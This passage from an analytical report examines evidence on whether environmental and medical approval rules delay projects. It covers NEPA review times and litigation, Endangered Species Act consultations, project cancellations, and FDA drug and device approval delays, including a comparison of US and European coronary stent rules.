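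The published averages imply that, excluding Hawaiian species, the 266 designations without a NEPA review took about 476 days on average. The reviewed ones took 596 days, so they go from being 93 days faster to 120 days slower. This isn't firm evidence that reviews cause delay, because there are only 36 reviewed designations and a few very slow ones can pull up the average. The medians hardly differ (383 days for the reviewed designations and 371 for all designations outside Hawaii).

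The 607 rules also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ruple and colleagues counted each of the 135 Hawaiian species in one notice as a separate rule. Species in the same notice follow the same timetable, so counting them separately adds little evidence about what slows a rule down. A significance test that treats them as independent will make the result look more precise than it is.

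The measured time also begins only when the agency publishes a proposed rule, so it leaves out any environmental study the agency did before then. Ruple and colleagues suggest that reviewed rules may receive more rigorous analysis before the proposal, which could explain why agencies changed them less afterwards. If so, the review may have shifted some of the work into this earlier, unmeasured period.

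The experiment shows that, for these rules, NEPA didn't add a delay between proposal and final decision long enough to be obvious in the averages. This is evidence against the claim that any contact with NEPA brings a process to a halt. But all but one of the reviews were environmental assessments, and every designation needed public comment and a study of economic effects anyway. An impact statement for a motorway adds much more work, and the builder can't start until it is done.

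### Communication, timing and funding

Most of the causes these studies name are problems of communication, timing or funding. Saying that such a problem "isn't NEPA" can mean that the project would have lost the time even without NEPA, or that officials could recover the time while keeping NEPA. If a delay would not have happened without NEPA but could be fixed while keeping it, only the second meaning applies, so both sides can describe the same delay and draw opposite conclusions.

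| What held things up | Would the project lose this time without the rule? | Could it be shorter with the rule in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies disagree about the project's purpose or alternatives | Mostly not | Yes, if they settle it earlier |
| The application is vague or incomplete | Not unless another law requires a similar one | Yes |
| The review starts late | No | Yes |
| The developer changes or shelves the project | Yes, apart from the time spent redoing studies | Partly |
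| The project has no construction money | Yes | No |
| The agency has too few staff | Not unless another permit needs them | Yes, if Congress pays for more |

Communication problems are often disputes about what the review should contain. In one of TransTech's cases, the Federal Highway Administration took 12 months to accept Kentucky's statement of why it needed two new bridges over the Ohio River. The wording determines which alternatives NEPA requires the agency to study, so without NEPA there would have been much less to argue about. In Alabama, conflict among landowners, local governments and the state's historical commission added ten months to the review of a cross-state highway. Separate laws on historic sites and parkland, not NEPA, required the studies at issue there.

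Many officials think reviews would go faster if discussions began earlier. Pleune's example is the NEXUS gas pipeline, whose developers considered 239 alternatives and variations before they applied and changed 91 percent of their original route. Pleune argues that agencies then processed the application faster. They may have, but the earlier work also took time, which isn't counted when a review is timed from the application. Some of the changes were also responses to landowners, whom a pipeline company would have had to deal with under any law.

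The order in which agencies do the work affects how long a review takes. Wisconsin did a feasibility study before starting the impact statement for a 17-mile bypass, and it completed 30 percent of the design to inform the review. The review took 33 months, with no reported environmental delay. Iowa had already dropped alternatives to a railway viaduct when a study of protected sites forced it to reconsider them, which took six months. Studying the sites earlier might have prevented this, although it was the law that required the state to reconsider.

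A review's recorded length includes any time when the developer has lost interest in the project. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny give shifting priorities, market conditions and suspended leases as likely reasons for some very long oil reviews. A long review can also help cause a change of plan, because it leaves more time for prices to fall, for an election to change the government's priorities or for the early studies to go out of date. The developer may then redesign the project, and the agency may have to redo some of its work.

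Reviews seem to go faster when a determined applicant is involved. Among the impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018, those for privately backed projects took 3.7 years on average, compared with 4.5 years for all projects. The time was saved mainly while the agency was preparing the draft and final statements, when a company can push for progress and supply information. The comparison is only suggestive, since many of the privately backed projects were energy projects or licence renewals rather than new public roads.

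Lack of funding was the most common answer when the Federal Highway Administration asked its field staff about slow reviews, but funding covers two different shortages. If a state has no money to build a road, the road will be late with or without a review, so the rule is not responsible for that part of the wait. A shortage of agency staff, however, delays a project only because the rule requires the developer to get something that only the agency can provide.

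The Bureau of Land Management had a severe staff shortage at its headquarters. Of the 311 permanent posts there, 132 were already vacant when the first Trump administration announced that it would move the office from Washington to Colorado. After the announcement, 81 people left, and less than a third of the posts remained filled. Permit staff elsewhere rely on guidance written at headquarters, and some told GAO that they were working from outdated versions. At the Forest Service, fighting wildfires has drawn money and staff away from other work, including environmental analysis.

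Pleune concludes that the choice between speed and environmental standards is "a false dilemma", because better staffing and coordination would speed up permits without weakening protection. Her argument is persuasive for the drilling offices, but applying it more generally assumes that Congress will pay for the staff every year. The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act provided roughly $1 billion for environmental reviews, but she warns that agencies can't build a stable workforce on money that may disappear. A legislator might reasonably judge a rule by how it would work with the staff agencies are likely to have, even if they ought to have more.

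### Paperwork written for a judge

NEPA's critics have a serious reply to the view that most delay comes from outside the law. They argue that agencies hold more meetings, study more alternatives and write longer documents because they can't know how much study will satisfy a judge. In their view, coordination problems are a normal consequence of the legal requirement, even if no section of the statute demands a particular meeting.

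Environmental impact statements have grown much longer. Soon after NEPA took effect, most statements for highways were under 15 pages, though many of those projects were already in development. The Council on Environmental Quality later found that the average impact statement ran to more than 600 pages without appendices, although its 1978 regulations had recommended no more than 150. Commenting on the reforms that the Trump administration proposed in 2020, the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Update to the Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions* argued that reviews had become too encyclopedic to help anyone decide and were vulnerable to "weaponization".

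Writers more sympathetic to NEPA describe the same behaviour. TransTech's consultants wrote that agencies concerned about lawsuits and permits often spend substantial time on alternatives proposed late. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny mostly blame other causes, but they say that agencies' aversion to litigation risk also contributes to delay and unwieldy documents. Federal reviews also took somewhat longer in the five states, including California and New York, whose own laws give citizens the most opportunity to challenge projects. The extra time came after agencies had finished the final statement and before the decision, which could reflect fear of a lawsuit or separate state reviews.

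Reviews also began to take longer, though the statute changed little. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the average impact statement for a highway took 2.2 years in the 1970s and 5.0 years in the early 1990s. One likely cause is court decisions that added to what a review must contain. Another possible cause is that Congress passed or strengthened several other environmental laws in the 1970s, and agencies handle compliance with many of them during the NEPA review.

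The reply holds for disputes over purpose and alternatives and for defensive writing, none of which would exist in the same form without NEPA. It fails for a road that has no construction money, and it holds only partly where another law would require the same study. Both sides are right about staff shortages, because the rule creates the work and Congress decides how many people there are to do it. But if fear of lawsuits is the main problem, new staff may write longer documents instead of finishing sooner, which weakens the case for solving the problem with money alone.

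An agency might choose to write less and accept more lawsuits. The Forest Service's record suggests what could happen. Its impact statements from 2010 to 2018 took 3.3 years on average, compared with 4.5 years for all agencies, and opponents have challenged its decisions in court at a higher rate. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny say nobody knows whether the speed led to the lawsuits, since the agency also makes decisions about logging and grazing that would be contentious however long the reviews took.

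The Supreme Court's 2025 decision offers a better test. If agencies write long reviews mainly because they fear judges, reviews that began after the ruling should be shorter, even in offices that have gained no staff. Researchers will have to wait for the answer because the quickest of these reviews will finish first, so an early average would show an improvement even if nothing had changed. They will also have to separate the effect of the ruling from that of the new procedures agencies adopted at about the same time.

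## How often do environmental rules block a project?

NEPA requires agencies to study environmental harm but not to prevent it. The US Endangered Species Act is stricter because it forbids federal agencies from approving a project that would threaten a listed species' survival. Two wildlife agencies have recorded how they applied this rule in more than 100,000 cases, so their records are a good place to check whether environmental rules often block projects outright.

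### How a species consultation works

The rule covers anything a federal agency does, pays for or permits. Suppose a company wants to build a dock in Florida and needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps may have to consult the National Marine Fisheries Service, which is responsible for most marine species and salmon, or the Fish and Wildlife Service, which covers species on land and in fresh water. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) describes the steps of a consultation.

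1. The Corps decides whether the dock could affect a listed species at all. If it finds "no effect", it can issue the permit without involving the wildlife agency.
2. If the dock may affect a species, the two agencies consult informally. The consultation ends there if the wildlife agency agrees that harm is unlikely.
3. If harm is likely, a formal consultation begins. The wildlife agency writes an opinion on whether the dock would jeopardise the species, meaning that it would appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival, or would damage its critical habitat.
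4. If the opinion finds jeopardy, the wildlife agency must suggest "reasonable and prudent alternatives", which are changes that would let the project go ahead legally.
5. If there are no such alternatives, the Corps can't approve the dock unless a special committee grants an exemption. (Ya-Wei Li, one of the study's authors, told a House committee that people call it the "God Squad", according to Li's written testimony.)

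A project can therefore harm some protected animals and still go ahead, as long as it doesn't put the whole species in jeopardy.

### Few findings of jeopardy and no recorded refusals

Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, analysed the consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between January 2008 and April 2015. According to an announcement on the website beSpacific, the Service stopped none of the more than 88,000 projects by finding that it would threaten a species' survival (a finding of "jeopardy"). *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7 Consultation Described in PNAS Articles*, a post on the law-firm blog Endangered Species Law and Policy, lists 81,461 informal consultations, with a median length of 13 days, and 6,829 formal ones, with a median of 62 days. Only two ended in a finding of jeopardy.

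The total of 88,290 consultations makes the result look stronger than it is. More than nine in ten were informal, so the Service had little reason to stop those projects. The 6,829 formal consultations are a better test, because only a formal consultation can lead to a refusal. Even the Pacific Legal Foundation, a critic of the Act, mistakenly wrote that all 88,290 were formal.

Evans and his co-authors did the same for the National Marine Fisheries Service, using its 24,893 consultations from 2000 to 2017. Officials found jeopardy in 72 of the 4,934 formal consultations, and in every case the project could go ahead if the applicant accepted the alternatives. Across the two agencies, officials found jeopardy in 74 of 11,763 formal consultations, or about 1 in 160. Neither study found a project that had stopped because no alternative existed. Many of the jeopardy findings had little to do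 with construction. A disproportionate share of the findings about Pacific salmon concerned pesticide approvals, and many of the findings about whales and turtles concerned fishing plans.

These studies can't rule out every kind of blockage, because an applicant who was allowed to proceed with changes may have rejected them or found that they made the project unprofitable. A published reply to Malcom and Li makes a broader version of this objection in its title, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations reveals nothing regarding their economic impacts*. That is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the data to show that the Act costs little. An irrigation scheme that had to take less water from a river would count as a project that went ahead, however much the farmers lost. But the reply doesn't undermine the narrower finding that outright refusals are extremely rare.

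Weak enforcement could also explain the low numbers. All three researchers who wrote the marine study have worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, or have published with its staff, and they do not want the Act relaxed. Li himself asked why the Fish and Wildlife Service had "virtually ceased finding that any projects threaten a species’ survival", according to Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act are not based on reality* (2015). The marine agency found jeopardy in 1.5 percent of its formal consultations, compared with less than 0.1 percent at the Fish and Wildlife Service. Some of the gap may arise because the marine agency often assesses small, separate populations of salmon, which a project can endanger more easily.

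Evansen, Li and Malcom (2020), in *Same law, diverging practice*, found signs that the two agencies also differ in thoroughness. They scored 123 consultations about sea turtles in Florida against the agencies' own handbook, and the marine agency's documents were more complete. One Fish and Wildlife Service office had approved some projects by putting a sticker on the request, with no written analysis. Only three of the 123 documents accounted for harm that officials had authorised in earlier consultations. If the agencies had the staff to do this every time, they might find jeopardy more often.

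The same study shows that a consultation can take a long time even when it blocks nothing. Formal consultations in the Florida sample lasted 371.5 days on average, and the longest took 1,691 days. That average is far above Malcom and Li's median of 62 days, partly because the sample included the slower marine agency. The handbook sets a limit of 135 days. The Fish and Wildlife Service met it in 80 percent of its formal consultations nationally and the marine agency in 30 percent. (These are elapsed times, and they include pauses.)

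Some of this time was avoidable. Evans and colleagues counted 159 formal consultations that turned out to be unnecessary because the Corps or the federal emergency agency had overestimated the harm from work on waterways. But letting agencies judge their own projects would put some species at risk. In 22 consultations, the agency had concluded that its proposed action was unlikely to harm a species, but the marine experts then found that the action would jeopardize that species.

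### One lawsuit in 450 decisions, or one in four projects?

Courts can delay a project that officials have approved. If a court finds that a NEPA review was inadequate, it can send the decision back for more study and issue an injunction, an order that stops work in the meantime. The agency can then correct the review and approve the project again, so losing in court does not necessarily end the project.

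The interruption can last for years. A court halted the Century Freeway in Los Angeles in 1972, when the state had already cleared a third of the route. The state settled with the opponents in 1979 and opened the road in 1993. The settlement required new housing that the state expected to cost $300 million, compared with an original budget of $500 million for the road. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) describes the case and cites a federal survey that counted an average of 115 NEPA lawsuits and 32 injunctions a year from 2001 to 2013.

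The 115 lawsuits a year amount to about one for every 450 federal decisions that need any kind of NEPA review, or 0.22 percent, according to Ruple and Tanana (2020) in *NEPA at 50*. Ruple and Race (2020) report the same rate in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*. Nobody counts these decisions, so Ruple and Tanana estimated the total at 51,300 a year by assuming that impact statements make up 1 percent of it. They counted draft statements as well as final ones. Leaving out the drafts would roughly double the rate to about one in 200, which is still very low.

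Bennon and Wilson looked only at large projects. They searched legal databases for lawsuits against 355 energy and transport projects whose final impact statements came out between 2010 and 2018. Opponents had sued over 100 of them, or 28 percent, and 89 of those cases included a NEPA claim.

| What the researchers counted | What happened | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal decisions under NEPA | Someone sued | 0.22% | Ruple and Tanana |
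| Environmental impact statements | A court gave a final judgment on the statement | 16.7% | Ruple and Tanana |
| Large energy and transport projects with an impact statement | Someone sued | 28% | Bennon and Wilson |
| The same large projects | The sponsor had cancelled by autumn 2022, for any reason | 14% | Bennon and Wilson |

These figures are compatible. Most NEPA decisions cover routine work, such as trail repairs, that people rarely challenge in court. Ruple and Tanana's estimate for impact statements is about 75 times their overall rate. It is still lower than Bennon and Wilson's 28 percent, partly because it excludes cases that ended in a settlement or dismissal.

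Ruple and Tanana think the 0.22 percent litigation rate is better evidence about NEPA than a few impact statements stuck in court. The rate does rebut the claim that the law has overwhelmed the government with lawsuits. But it is almost no help to a company planning a power line, and new technology mostly needs large projects. Bennon and Wilson's denominator, which counts large projects, is therefore better for judging whether environmental rules delay technology.

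Bennon and Wilson's results for single technologies are less reliable. They found lawsuits against 64 percent of solar projects and 38 percent of wind projects, but their sample had only 22 solar and 13 wind projects. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports the opposite order, with lawsuits against nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects. For pipelines, Bennon and Wilson give the share sued as 50 percent in one place and 56 percent in another, a difference of one pipeline out of 18. It seems safe to say that opponents often sue over large energy projects, but these figures are too uncertain to show which kind they sue over most.

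### Winning in court and losing the project

*Understanding NEPA Litigation*, a Breakthrough Institute study of 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022, found that government agencies won about 80 percent of them, according to the summary in *The Breakthrough Institute NEPA Litigation Report* (2024). The institute, a think tank that wants Congress to limit NEPA lawsuits, concluded that they mostly serve to delay projects.

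The environmental law blog Legal Planet objected that a study of appeals misses the many cases that end in district court. The institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, added district courts and covered more than 1,400 cases. The median project spent a year and seven months in legal proceedings. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) called the new report better and more open about its limits, but complained that its recommendations did not reflect those limits.

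The year and seven months is the length of the legal proceedings, not the delay to the project. A developer may be free to keep building unless a judge issues an injunction, although lenders may not want to finance construction until the case is over.

The government's high success rate doesn't show that the lawsuits were baseless, either. In Ruple and Tanana's data, the government won 78.6 percent of cases that ended in a clear judgment for it or an order to redo the work. But in a later set of cases, sorted by the issue that decided them, it won only 58.3 percent of those about whether an impact statement was adequate. On that issue, opponents of the largest projects had a good case about four times in ten.

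A developer can also win nearly every case and still not build. Cape Wind, a planned offshore wind farm in Massachusetts, took from 2001 to 2009 to get its permits. Its developer then won 31 of 32 lawsuits, according to the Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy*, but the wind farm was never built. The institute, which campaigns for faster permits, blames wealthy owners of beachfront property who used the courts to delay the project. Bennon and Wilson explain that delay can stop a project because contracts expire, prices change and political supporters leave office while it waits. Counting only court defeats would therefore classify Cape Wind as a success for the developer.

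### Why sponsors cancel large projects

Of Bennon and Wilson's 355 projects, 47 percent were operating by autumn 2022, 24 percent were under construction, 16 percent were still in planning, and 14 percent had been formally cancelled by their sponsors (shares are rounded). The last figure covers cancellations for every reason, so environmental rules can have caused only some of them. The share of projects blocked by these rules could still be higher than 14 percent, because some projects in planning had shown little recent activity and may never be built, and the data leave out any project that its sponsor dropped before the final impact statement.

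Projects that faced a lawsuit were more likely to be cancelled, even after Bennon and Wilson accounted for the type of project. The lawsuits may have caused some of these cancellations. But an unpopular project with shaky finances is more likely both to attract a lawsuit and to fail, and Bennon and Wilson can't separate the two explanations with their data. Projects with longer reviews were also cancelled more often, but this link disappeared once they allowed for the few projects that still had no final decision.

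Who pays for a project also affects whether it is recorded as cancelled. A private company with money at risk has good reason to build or give up quickly, while a state can leave a highway in its plans for decades. Sponsors cancelled 32 percent of the solar projects and 31 percent of the wind projects, compared with 6 percent of new highways. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that environmental rules are much harder on clean energy than on roads, because 59 percent of the solar projects were already running, while 65 percent of the new highways were still in planning or under construction.

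A solar farm can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety or environmental rules. The county's zoning may forbid it, the grid connection may cost too much, or the buyer for its electricity may pull out. *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, a Resources article on the same research as the Resources for the Future paper, notes in its subtitle that permits and lawsuits are "not the only obstacles". Counting every cancelled wind or solar project as blocked by environmental law would therefore overstate the law's effect.

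Local opposition is harder to classify. Neighbours who dislike the view of a wind farm may sue over a missing bird study, because that is the claim a court will hear. Without the environmental rule they could not bring that lawsuit, but they might persuade the county to refuse a zoning permit instead. So the rule blocked the project only if the county would have granted the permit despite their opposition.

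### Projects that developers changed or never proposed

Critics of environmental rules can attribute all of these low numbers to deterrence. A strict rule may formally block few projects because developers have already redesigned or dropped those it would have blocked.

There is good evidence that companies redesign projects during review. Ruple and Tanana describe earlier research by Ruple and Mark Capone on oil and gas fields in the American West, which compared what companies proposed in the draft impact statement with what the government finally approved. The number of wells fell by less than 1 percent, but companies changed how they would drill, and expected emissions of nitrogen oxides fell by 24 percent. The review may not explain the whole drop in emissions, since drilling technology was improving at the time, and a company that expects to bargain may start with a dirtier plan than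 it needs.

Other changes keep a project out of the longest kind of review, the environmental impact statement. Ruple and Tanana write that much of modern NEPA practice consists of showing that a project's effects are too small to require one, often by changing the project. From 2016 to 2019 the Bureau of Land Management completed reviews of 4,600 oil and gas projects and wrote impact statements for only two. Developers may have made their plans less harmful, or the agency may have been lenient in deciding which effects were significant.

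Redesign can be very expensive. Bennon and Wilson cite a history of large American projects by Alan Altshuler and David Luberoff, who found that after about 1970 planners moved new airports far outside cities, put urban highways in tunnels and ran new railways along existing routes. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", a motorway tunnel under the city centre, signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or make up for its effects, partly to avoid lawsuits. These agreements accounted for half the project's cost. The tunnel was not blocked, but its cost might deter other cities from building one.

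Evidence about projects that nobody proposed is much weaker. Federal agencies completed 1,776 impact statements in 1976, 577 in 1984, and between 120 and 167 a year in the 2010s. Bennon and Wilson take this as a sign that agencies and developers pursued fewer projects with large environmental effects. That is probably true, but the fall has other causes too. Congress and the agencies exempted more kinds of work, and agencies became more selective about which projects needed a full statement. The Forest Service, which writes more impact statements than any other agency, lost 64 percent of its funding for land management planning between 1999 and 2015. We therefore can't tell from these counts how much of the fall came from projects that were never proposed.

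A stronger hint comes from the five states with the most demanding environmental laws of their own, among them California and New York. Bennon and Wilson found that sponsors in these states were less likely to cancel large projects, after allowing for lawsuits. They suggest that public agencies there may only propose projects with strong political support, because others would be too easy to stop. If they are right, a low cancellation rate could result from strict rules. But they didn't test this explanation, and the mix of projects in those states may account for the difference.

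Researchers could check whether developers avoid environmental review by comparing solar farms on either side of a federal land boundary. A solar farm on federal desert needs a NEPA review, while one on private land nearby may not if it has no federal money and needs no federal permit. If developers build mostly on the private side even though sunlight and access to power lines are just as good on the federal side, they are probably avoiding the review. Counting every solar farm missing from the federal side as blocked would still be wrong, because some would have been built on the private side instead.

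## Do approval rules delay medicines and medical devices?

Approval rules clearly delay medicines and medical devices. A drug company with a finished medicine can do little except wait for permission to sell it, whereas a pipeline developer can use the months of an environmental review to buy land. Researchers disagree about how much of the delay is necessary and whether the benefits to patients justify it.

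### Gathering the evidence and deciding on it

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it normally has to test it on people in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 is much larger, and researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment. The company then sends the results to the FDA, whose staff check them and decide whether the drug is safe and effective.

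Clinical trials take years and the FDA's decision takes months, but the FDA also affects how long the trials take. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, explain that for the riskiest medical devices the FDA has a large influence on a trial's design, its length and what it measures. If the FDA is slow to explain its requirements, it can lengthen a trial long before the company applies for approval.

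The evidence a device needs depends on its class. Class I covers low-risk products such as elastic bandages, and their makers generally just register the factory. The maker of a Class II device, such as an infusion pump, usually has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which may take only laboratory tests and a small clinical study. Class III devices, such as coronary stents (small mesh tubes that doctors use to treat narrowed heart arteries), generally need randomised trials.

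*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young device companies. By their own estimates, getting through the FDA cost them an average of $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device, and the Class II process delayed sales by ten months. The estimates don't show how much testing the companies would have done anyway.

### The drug lag

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show that a new medicine was safe but not that it worked. That year, Congress began requiring proof of efficacy for approval (Mulligan, 2022).

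In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the change had done more harm than good. He concluded that before it, consumers' losses from useless or dangerous drugs had been "trivial compared to their gains from innovation". In the same year William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, where patients could get many new medicines earlier. The US delay became known as the "drug lag".

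Peltzman's conclusion depends on how well the missing drugs would have worked. If the efficacy requirement mostly kept out drugs that didn't work, a fall in new launches is what Congress wanted. It is also hard to tell from one country's history how much of the fall the law caused, since drug research may have been getting harder at the same time. Defenders of approval also argue that strict review can increase demand and encourage companies to enter a market, an argument Rogers attributes to the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues. Presumably doctors are more willing to prescribe a new drug when they trust the tests behind it.

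Comparing countries avoids some of these problems but adds another. A medicine may arrive late because the agency was slow or because the company applied late, and the launch date doesn't show which. Americans now tend to get new medicines sooner than patients elsewhere, and drug companies have long credited faster American reviews. Brown University School of Public Health's *Timing is everything* (2026) describes a study that found the differences owe more to when companies submit their drugs than to review speed, especially for drugs that offer little added benefit. A company might apply late in a country because it expects a lower price there, which has nothing to do with the regulator. But it might also apply late because the country requires a longer trial, in which case the approval rule causes the delay even if the agency reviews applications quickly.

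Mulligan argues that while patients wait for an approved treatment, many of them use alternatives outside the FDA's jurisdiction, which may be neither safe nor effective. Slow approval can therefore expose people to the kind of harm the rule is supposed to prevent, and a count of late drugs does not include that harm.

### Paying for reviewers and setting deadlines

In 1991 the FDA took 33 months on average to review a new drug, according to Wall Street Journal figures in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers. In return, the agency accepted targets for how quickly it would decide. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. A decision can be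 a refusal or a request for more data, so meeting the target doesn't guarantee that a drug goes on sale.

The average review had fallen to 19 months by 2001. The law funded more staff but kept the requirement to prove efficacy, so the 14-month drop roughly measures how long companies had been waiting for the agency rather than for evidence. The measure is rough because the fees and the targets began at the same time, so the averages can't show how much each contributed. Other changes at the FDA during the 1990s may also have helped.

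Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, tried to weigh the benefits of this speed against the harm. They estimated that the economic gains from earlier access to drugs were equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies had submitted under the first two rounds of the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They calculated that these drugs had led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, which they called an extreme upper bound.

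On these figures, the gains were at least three times the losses. The upper bound overstates the losses in one way, because some of those drugs would have reached the market and harmed people even under slower reviews. But it covers only drugs that companies withdrew, so it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with serious side effects, even those a longer review might have caught.

Deadlines may cause harm that averages don't show. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, studied whether drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. KFF Health News reports that these drugs had more problems than those the agency had examined for longer. One explanation is that reviewers short of time approved drugs they would otherwise have questioned further.

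Drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems than drugs that took even longer, which would be surprising if the only explanation were that they were harder cases to begin with. FDA staff also disputed the data. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected some of the data and stood by their main conclusion.

Even if Carpenter and colleagues are right, the user-fee law may still have done more good than harm. They compared approvals by their timing around a deadline, while Philipson and colleagues estimated the overall value of faster reviews. Hiring more reviewers could be worthwhile even if holding them to a fixed date on a difficult application is a mistake. The FDA's targets allowed it to take longer on some applications, since they covered 90 percent of applications and were not legally binding. But the agency had a strong incentive to meet them because it needs Congress to renew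 the fees.

### Why the first device takes longer

A company that brings out a new kind of device may have to wait longer for approval than the competitors who copy it. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the first high-risk device in a category spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in approval than later ones. This implies about 21 months for a later device and 28 for the first. Earlier studies of drugs had found that companies that moved early had an advantage.

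Stern distinguished uncertainty about a new technology itself from uncertainty about what an application should contain and how to present it. If regulators have never seen a type of heart implant before, they may not know what could go wrong with it, and they may also not have decided which tests they want. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell meaningfully after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device.

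So part of the extra wait appears to come from unclear expectations, which the FDA could fix without asking for less evidence. However, reviewers' experience may explain some of the link between guidelines and faster reviews. The FDA may be more likely to publish guidelines once it is familiar with a type of device, and more experienced reviewers would probably have been faster even without guidelines.

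Stern estimated that the extra wait accounts for more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. That is $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*. Large companies can absorb this more easily than small ones, and Stern found that small firms were less likely to be first in a new category. The extra cost of going first could explain this, but small firms may also hold back because they have less money for research.

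### Eleven stents or thirty-nine

For many years a company could sell a stent in the European Union with much less evidence than it needed in the United States. European law required the company to show that the stent was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required proof that the stent was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial. In Europe the company could choose which "notified body", a private organisation that certifies products, reviewed its application.

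Grennan and Town used this difference to study the drawbacks of the additional testing and whether its benefits outweighed them. They collected monthly data from 2004 to 2013 on stent purchases and prices at 372 American and 416 European hospitals, along with clinical trial results. They argue that the two systems differed because of political history, not anything about stents. Congress passed its device law in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured thousands of women, while European governments in 1993 were trying to avoid another slow attempt to harmonise national rules.

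| Coronary stents, 2004–2013 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |
| Share with a published trial before launch | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median time spent in trials | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier on average, or 17 months earlier for the more advanced stents that release a drug. The ten-month average is close to the nine extra months that companies spent in American trials, which suggests that evidence requirements caused most of the delay. Trials in both regions typically followed patients for a year, and the American trials took longer mainly because they recruited a thousand more people. Faster recruitment could therefore have shortened the delay without weakening the evidence.

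Most of the difference in choice came from stents that never reached the United States. They made up 81 percent of the products sold in Europe, but only 23 percent of the stents that doctors used there. Some manufacturers may have decided that an American trial would cost more than they could earn, in which case the rule kept their products out. Others may have had no plans to sell in the United States. Counting products also overstates what an individual doctor lost, because the average hospital used only five different stents in the United States and eight in Europe.

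To test whether doctors learned anything useful from the extra trials, Grennan and Town compared stents on sale in Europe that were undergoing American trials with those that weren't. European doctors' use of the stents in trials increased and became steadier over time, as one would expect if they were learning from the results. Their use of the other stents did neither, although uncertainty about quality was similar for both groups at the start. Doctors seemed to learn almost nothing about a stent's quality from ordinary hospital use, probably because nobody was systematically linking stents to patients' outcomes.

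Grennan and Town then built a model to estimate the trial length that would bring the greatest total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers. The best policy required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than European rules did, and American policy was not statistically distinguishable from it. More testing could have raised the total benefit in Europe by 3 to 7 percent. Europe also benefited from the American rule. If the FDA had required no more testing than European regulators did, Europeans would have lost 6.4 percent of the benefit they got from stents.

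These results are good evidence that a real delay can be worthwhile. But they apply to one well-established technology, and because both regions required safety tests, comparing them can't show how much those tests were worth. The model also leaves out effects on early research. If the cost of American trials discouraged someone from inventing a better stent, that stent would be missing from both markets.

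Companies could also sell a device earlier and gather more of the evidence afterwards. In Grennan and Town's most optimistic case, where doctors learn as much after approval as they would from trials and at no extra cost, the total benefit rises by 15 to 18 percent. European experience with cancer drugs suggests that later evidence can be slow to arrive. *Conditional approval* lets a company sell a medicine while still collecting data. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* found a median of almost four years between a conditional approval and the last deadline for the missing evidence. More than half of the medicines still had only conditional approval when the study ended.

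Europe has since tightened its device rules, and certification there is no longer quick. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* cites industry surveys in which the median device took about 19 to 22 months from application to certificate. A substantial share of that time went to steps before the technical assessment and to issuing the certificate afterwards. Nobody learns much about a device during those steps, so this part of the delay is harder to defend than a longer trial. However, companies chose whether to answer the surveys, and no outsider has audited the results. From 2028, every notified body will have to publish its median times.

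### When a device moves to a lighter class

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class after learning more about its risks. Rogers used these changes to study what happens when approval becomes easier. He looked at 12 types moved from Class III to Class II, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, and a larger group moved from Class II to Class I, including ventilator tubing.

He measured the change in patents, new products and injuries for each reclassified device type, then subtracted the change for similar types that stayed in the same class. This prevents a general boom in medical invention from looking like an effect of the lighter rules. He also left out the changes from Class III to Class II that manufacturers had requested, because they might have done so when they already had products ready. The remaining changes were hard for companies to predict. The FDA took nearly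 ten years to reclassify contact lenses, so even a decision to relax a rule can come late.

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and new device submissions rose by 140 to 337 percent, depending on the comparison group. (Rogers also gives the top of the range as 315 percent.) The number of new firms submitting devices rose by 600 percent. These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Before the change, a typical device type had eight patents and one submission a year, and a new firm entered about once a decade, so a 600 percent increase means about seven new firms a decade.

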